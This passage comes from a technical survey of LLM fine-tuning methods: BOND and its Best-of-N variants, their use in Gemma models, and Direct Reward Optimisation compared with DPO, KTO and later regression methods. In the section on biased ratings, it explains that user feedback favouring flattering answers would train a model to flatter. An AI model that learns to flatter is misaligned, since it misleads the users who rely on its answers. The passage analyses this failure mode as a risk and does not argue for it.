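The larger concern is drift. J-BOND's penalties tie the policy to an anchor that also moves, so nothing holds the policy near its starting point. In the Gemma experiments, the KL divergence from the reference policy rose steadily throughout training. This roughly matches the Best-of-N formula, which puts the divergence at log N − (N − 1)/N. Once N is large, each further round of Best-of-2 doubles N and adds about 0.7 to the divergence, so the divergence grows steadily if the policy completes its rounds at a steady pace.

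Sessa and colleagues present it as an advantage that BOND doesn't need a fixed penalty strength, and getting a range of trade-offs from a single run is convenient. But the developer still has to decide when to stop, and stopping too late over-optimises the reward model, just as choosing too large an N would.

In *Faster WIND*, Yang, Mei and colleagues (2024) worked out what happens to a policy when Best-of-N is repeated. If each round starts only from the previous one, the policy ends up producing only the responses with the highest reward. If each round also mixes in some of the original reference policy, with suitable weights, the policy settles at a compromise between winning comparisons and staying close to the reference. J-BOND has nothing that pulls the policy back to the original model, so training has to be stopped early to keep the two close.

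### Other ways to distil Best-of-N

Yang and colleagues also call iterative BOND "prohibitively expensive" because each round needs several samples. Their alternative, WIND, trains the policy to win as many comparisons as possible against any rival policy, with a penalty for moving away from the reference. They prove that when this penalty is weak, the result is close to the endpoint of repeated Best-of-N. They report that WIND performs at least as well as J-BOND, and samples and trains more efficiently.

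The method most similar to BOND is variational Best-of-N, or vBoN. Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, where they independently arrived at the same target distribution but used only backward KL and a fixed N. They trained a small GPT-2 model to write positive film reviews and compared methods by their trade-offs between quality and drift. Among the fine-tuned models, vBoN produced half of the points with the best trade-offs on each of two plots. DPO produced 42% on one and 10% on the other, and PPO 4% and 33%. Best-of-N sampling itself did better than any of them. Simply fine-tuning on the outputs that Best-of-N selected gave a poor trade-off, which fits the weak results for forward KL in the BOND experiments.

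In the ICLR version, Sessa and colleagues compare J-BOND with vBoN on Gemma 7B, using five values of N from 4 to 512, and J-BOND has the better trade-off. The comparison is not quite fair to vBoN. The original method estimates p from many samples, which they considered impractical with millions of prompts, so their version used J-BOND's crude two-sample reward. They also tested J-BOND separately with five values of w, and an equal mix of forward and backward KL did better than backward KL alone. This test is better evidence for the Jeffreys divergence because only w changes.

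A third method, BoNBoN, learns from both the best and the worst of N responses, the same kind of pair that West-of-N uses to train a reward model. As Amini and colleagues describe it, training makes the best response more likely and also pushes the best and worst apart by an amount that depends on N and follows from the Best-of-N formula. For N = 4, the logarithm of π/π_ref should average 5.5 higher for the best response than for the worst. BoNBoN supplied only 4% and 7% of the best points in the film-review test, but that was a small experiment run by the developers of a competing method.

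### Use in Google's Gemma models

In July 2024, Sessa and colleagues wrote that J-BOND had already been used to fine-tune several released models. These were the 2B and 7B versions of Gemma 1.1, the 2B and 9B versions of RecurrentGemma, and CodeGemma 1.1, a model for programming. They noted that the Gemma 1.1 7B chat model beat a similar Mistral model on safety and instruction following. This is weak evidence about J-BOND, because the two models also differ in their data, architecture and earlier training. The ICLR version omits the passage about these models.

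The Gemma Team's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a reinforcement learning phase based on "improved versions" of BOND, WARM and WARP, but does not explain the improvements. WARM and WARP are related Google methods. WARM averages the weights of several reward models, and WARP averages the weights of several policies. The rewards came from models trained on human feedback, from running code, and from checking answers to math problems.

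It is less clear whether Google still uses BOND. The Gemma Team's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a post-training approach similar to Gemma 3's, with an added mode in which the model reasons before it answers. It doesn't name BOND or cite the paper. But Severyn is among the contributors, and Sessa, Dadashi and several of their BOND co-authors are core contributors, so Google may well still use some version of the method.

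## Learning from single ratings: Direct Reward Optimisation

DRO trains the policy directly on individually rated responses, which Richemond and colleagues call single-trajectory data. West-of-N and BOND instead rely on a reward model trained on preference pairs.

### What a thumbs-up costs

A paid rater has to read two responses to make one comparison. A user who gives a thumbs-up has already asked the question and read the answer, so the rating takes one click. User logs mostly contain single responses like this, which pairwise methods can't use.

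Comparisons also become less informative as models improve. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, when two responses' scores differ by 0.2, raters pick the better one only 55% of the time, so nearly half the labels are wrong. Single ratings partly share this problem. If users give a thumbs-up to 95% of a strong model's answers, it is hard to tell from the ratings which of those answers were excellent.

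### Why DPO needs pairs

Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov, later a co-author of the DRO paper, introduced with colleagues in 2023, already does without a separate reward model. It starts from the solution to the KL-penalised objective. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log[π\*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + V(x)

where V(x) = β log Z(x) is the normalising term on the scale of the reward. V depends on the prompt but not on the response. It lies between the average and the highest reward of the reference policy's responses, so it works as a benchmark for each prompt. Like Z, it is impossible to compute exactly.

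DPO gets rid of V by subtraction. Two responses to the same prompt share the same V, so it cancels from the difference between their rewards. Putting that difference into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the loss for one pair:

−log σ(β log[π(y₊|x)/π_ref(y₊|x)] − β log[π(y₋|x)/π_ref(y₋|x)])

With a single response there is nothing to subtract, and V stays in the equation.

The drawback of the subtraction is that DPO controls only the gap between the two responses. Its loss is the same whether training doubles the winner's probability and leaves the loser's alone, or halves the winner's and quarters the loser's. In the second case, the lost probability goes to other responses, which may be worse than both. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, show that when training uses only stored responses,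 DPO's implicit penalty can push probability towards responses outside the data. The effect grows as the policy drifts. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, argue that a fixed target for each response makes training more stable. DRO sets such targets, but doing so requires a value for V.

### KTO and its shared reference point

The DRO authors' main point of comparison is Kahneman–Tversky Optimisation (KTO), a slightly earlier method for single ratings. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, based it on prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses against a reference point. KTO learns from responses marked desirable or undesirable. Let d = log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], and let z be the reference point. Leaving out optional weights, the loss is

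1 − σ(β(d − z)) for a desirable response, and σ(β(d − z)) for an undesirable one.

Training therefore raises the probability of desirable responses and lowers that of undesirable ones.

Richemond and colleagues write that KTO assumes a constant normalising term for all prompts in a batch. The KTO paper only partly supports this. KTO does share one number, z, across a batch, but z estimates the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy, not V. To estimate z with little computation, KTO matches each prompt with the response to a different prompt, averages the log-ratios, and replaces a negative average with zero. Matrenok and colleagues write that KTO drops the normalising term and maximises a model of human utility instead. A fairer criticism is that KTO has a different objective from standard RLHF.

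### The DRO loss

DRO learns V alongside the policy. For each record, the loss is

½ (r(x, y) − V(x) − β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)])²

The quantity in brackets, called the residual, is the part of the rating that V and the policy together fail to account for.

Take a prompt with two possible responses, each with a 50% probability under the reference policy. Response A has a reward of 1, response B has 0, and β = 1. Then

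V = log[(e¹ + e⁰)/2] = 0.620

and the ideal policy raises A to 0.5 · e^(1 − 0.620) = 0.731. Both residuals are zero:

- A: 1 − 0.620 − log(0.731/0.5) = 0
- B: 0 − 0.620 − log(0.269/0.5) = 0

For a second example prompt, both responses have a reward of 1, so V = 1 and the ideal policy leaves both at 50%. If the two prompts had to share one V, set at the average of 0.81, both responses to the second prompt would look 0.19 better than expected, and training would push both probabilities up although neither response is better than the other. On the first prompt, A would look only 0.19 better than expected instead of 0.38, so it would get half the credit it should. KTO's z can't replace V in this loss, because the ideal policy's KL divergence is 0.11 on the first prompt and 0 on the second.

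Richemond and colleagues prove that the ideal policy and its V minimise the loss. This pair is the only minimiser if, for every prompt, the process that produced the stored responses could produce exactly the same set of responses as the reference policy. The ideal pair minimises the loss because it makes every residual zero, and a sum of squares can't be negative. Any pair with zero loss must satisfy the same equation for every response. Because the policy's probabilities add up to 1, only one V is possible, and that V determines the policy.

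Without the condition, the answer is no longer unique. If the data for the first prompt could contain only response A, the loss would be zero both with A at 50% and V = 1 and with A at 90% and V = 0.41.

The theorem also applies to the average over all possible responses, not to a finite log. If each prompt appears only once, with one response, V can memorise the ratings, and the loss falls to zero without any change to the policy. DRO therefore depends on the value network generalising across similar prompts, which is probably its greatest practical difficulty.

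A second result in the paper bounds the error that an inaccurate V can cause. Suppose V is off by 0.1, and no response is more than twice as likely under the trained policy as in the data. Each response's probability can then be wrong by a factor of at most 1.2 when β = 1, or 7.4 when β = 0.1. The error disappears if the responses in the data come from the trained policy itself.

### How DRO-V trains the two networks

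DRO-V, the main practical version, uses one network for the policy and another for V. Each training step has four parts:

1. Draw a batch of records from the fixed dataset.
2. Compute each record's residual, e = r − V(x) − βd.
3. Adjust the value network in the direction e · ∇V(x).
4. Adjust the policy in the direction e · ∇log π(y|x).

If a response is rated higher than expected, training therefore makes it more likely and raises V for that prompt. A lower rating than expected reduces both the response's probability and V.

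Richemond and colleagues update the policy using the gradient they derive, divided by β, which they found worked better. Their pseudo-code omits a factor of β from the penalty, so the residual becomes r − V − d. The two versions agree when β = 1, the value used for the main results.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, subtracting a baseline such as V only reduces noise, because the responses come from the policy being trained. DRO uses responses from elsewhere, so removing V would change the policy it learns. For the same reason, DRO penalises the squared log-ratio instead of the KL divergence. *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (Tang, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) supports this choice with a small simulation on stored responses, in which the usual KL-penalised update did not reach the ideal policy but an update based on the squared penalty did.

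DRO-P, a version that needs less compute, has no value network. For any given policy, the best V is the average of r − βd over responses to that prompt, and substituting it turns the loss into a variance. This variance can't be estimated from a single response per prompt, so DRO-P measures it across a batch of different prompts. In effect it gives them all one shared V, a simplification that the DRO paper criticises in KTO. DRO-P beat the SFT model but did worse than DRO-V.

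### Tests on UltraFeedback

Richemond and colleagues trained T5 models with 770 million and 3 billion parameters on scored responses from UltraFeedback, after rescaling the scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They used PaLM 2, an earlier Google language model, to judge the results on five sets of 1,000 prompts.

| Win rate | 770M model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| DRO-V against SFT | 78.9% | 81.5% |
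| KTO against SFT | 67.5% | 78.2% |
| DRO-V against KTO | 63.4% | 57.5% |

KTO thus won 36.6% of the direct comparisons with the smaller model and 42.5% with the larger one. DRO-V's lead shrank considerably with the larger model, but it still exceeds the noise in judging, since the reported standard deviations are about one point.

DRO-V had an important advantage in this comparison because it used the full numerical scores, whereas KTO used only whether each score was above or below its batch average. KTO therefore treated a slightly above-average response the same as an outstanding one. With real thumbs-up data, both methods would get the same binary signal, and DRO-V would lose this advantage.

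KTO may also have needed more tuning. The DRO paper tests three values of β for it and uses the largest, 5.0, whereas Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend values between 0.01 and 0.5. They also find that KTO is most sensitive to the learning rate, but the DRO paper reports no learning-rate search for KTO.

DRO-V was fairly robust to its settings. On the 770M model, its win rate against SFT was 70.5% with β = 0.1, 78.9% with β = 1 and 76.6% with β = 5. All three beat KTO's best result of 67.5%. Changing the value network's learning rate 50-fold moved the win rate by only about two points.

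The choice of networks mattered much more. After a shorter run of 10,000 steps, DRO-V won 76.6% of comparisons with separate networks and 55.5% when the policy and V shared one. With separate networks but a single V for the whole batch, it won 72.1%. A prompt-specific V therefore added about 4.5 points, a useful but modest gain for the idea at the centre of the theory. DRO with a batch-wide V still scored higher than KTO in its full run, so a shared constant can't explain most of KTO's deficit. DRO's use of the full scores and a squared loss more likely explains it.

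UltraFeedback is also a poor stand-in for user feedback. Its ratings are GPT-4 scores, not clicks. The same prompt could also appear with several rated responses, which makes V much easier to learn than in a log with one response per prompt. No human judged the final answers either. In one example, the task is to say whether a book review is good or bad. The KTO model answers "Good Review", while the DRO-V model writes a long paragraph that calls the tone positive and the sentiment ambivalent.

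Richemond and colleagues did not test DPO, so their results don't show whether DRO-V can compete with pairwise training. KTO allows only an uncertain indirect comparison. Ethayarajh and colleagues report that KTO matches or beats DPO on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters, and *SLIME* (2026) repeats this finding in its review of earlier methods, but Matrenok and colleagues cite other experiments in which KTO did worse. Richemond and colleagues also call their study limited in scale and number of tasks.

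### Noisy, biased and missing ratings

Random errors in user ratings would weaken DRO's training signal without changing its direction. If 20% of clicks were reversed, the expected rewards in the two-response example would be 0.8 and 0.2 instead of 1 and 0, and the probability of the better response would rise to 65% instead of 73%. This assumes enough data for the errors to average out. In a small dataset, a squared loss gives the most weight to the records that fit worst, including misclicks. KTO gives little weight to records that fit very badly, which reduces the effect of wrong labels but can also prevent it from learning from difficult records with correct labels.

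Systematic errors do more harm than random ones. If users rate flattering answers higher, DRO will teach the model to flatter, because skipping the reward model doesn't remove errors in the ratings. The value network can correct for a bias that affects every response to a prompt equally, such as low ratings for all answers about tax, but not for one that favours some answers over others.

Most users never rate an answer, and those who do may be unusual. Suppose 10% of dissatisfied users click thumbs-down but only 1% of satisfied users click thumbs-up. A response that satisfies 99% of users would then get 91% positive ratings, while one that satisfies 90% would get only 47%. The first response would still rank higher, but the gap would grow from 9 points to 44, and DRO would favour it too strongly. If users' willingness to click also depended on the answer's style, even the ranking could change.

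The best evidence that a method can handle unbalanced feedback comes from tests of KTO. Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded up to 90% of the desirable responses for a 7B Llama model and gave the remaining ones more weight, and KTO still matched DPO. In another test, they kept only one response per prompt, which cut the data by 72%. KTO won 63% of comparisons against the dataset's target answers and DPO won 60%, a difference within the margin of error. Richemond and colleagues ran no comparable tests of DRO. Ethayarajh and colleagues also warn that feedback datasets don't represent the wider population, and that KTO's default settings favour the majority when people disagree.

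### Regression methods since 2024

Later researchers have kept the squared loss but found other ways to handle V. Matrenok and colleagues replace the reward with its rank among the reference policy's responses, as BOND does, but use the rank itself instead of its logarithm. For a prompt with no ties, ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which gives

Z = β(e^(1/β) − 1)

for every prompt. With β = 0.1, V is always 0.77. The shared constant that would mislead DRO on raw rewards is exactly right for ranks. Estimating Z from raw rewards can be hopeless by comparison: for rewards that follow a standard bell curve, they calculate that β = 0.1 would require about 10⁴⁰ samples.

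Their method, QRPO, raised an 8B Llama model's average pass rate on LeetCode programming problems from 20.9% to 32.7%, while DPO raised it to 30.2%. In chat tests, QRPO did best on the Llama model and roughly tied with the strongest alternatives on a Mistral model. They did not compare it with DRO, which has no open implementation and which they considered more complex and less stable because it trains two networks together.

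In *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025) estimate V before training by sampling eight responses per prompt from the reference policy. Their rewards are 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so no rare, very large reward can distort the estimate. At each training step, the policy generates one new response per prompt and learns from the same squared residual as DRO. With a 7B Qwen model on competition mathematics, training took 11 hours, compared with about 20 each for PPO and GRPO, another reinforcement learning algorithm. Accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark was 76.2%, compared with 74.4% for PPO and 73.2% for GRPO.

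This success is weaker evidence for DRO than it might seem from the shared loss. Brantley and colleagues use β = 0.5 to estimate V but β = 0.001 to train the policy, so their V isn't the true normalising term for the loss. The mismatch probably does little harm because the responses come from the current policy, where errors in V matter least. When DRO learns from old logs, the responses don't come from the current policy, so errors in V can matter more.

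Tang and colleagues, including two DRO co-authors, avoid V by collecting several responses to each prompt and comparing each one's score with the average score of the others. All three alternatives need a way to score extra responses. A program can check a mathematical answer, and a reward model can score a chat reply, but a user's click on an old response doesn't rate a new one, so none of the three can replace DRO for raw thumbs-up data.

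The only direct retest of DRO so far appears to be in *ShiQ* (Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2025), which Richemond co-authored. Clavier and colleagues object to the memory that DRO-V's second network requires, and they replace V with a quantity calculated from the language model's own outputs. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, DRO and DPO both reached lower rewards than ShiQ with a 7B model. The paper describes DRO in its two-network form, so the result seems to count against DRO-V itself. The evidence is limited because the developers of a competing method ran the test, and a reward model scored the answers to only 128 prompts.
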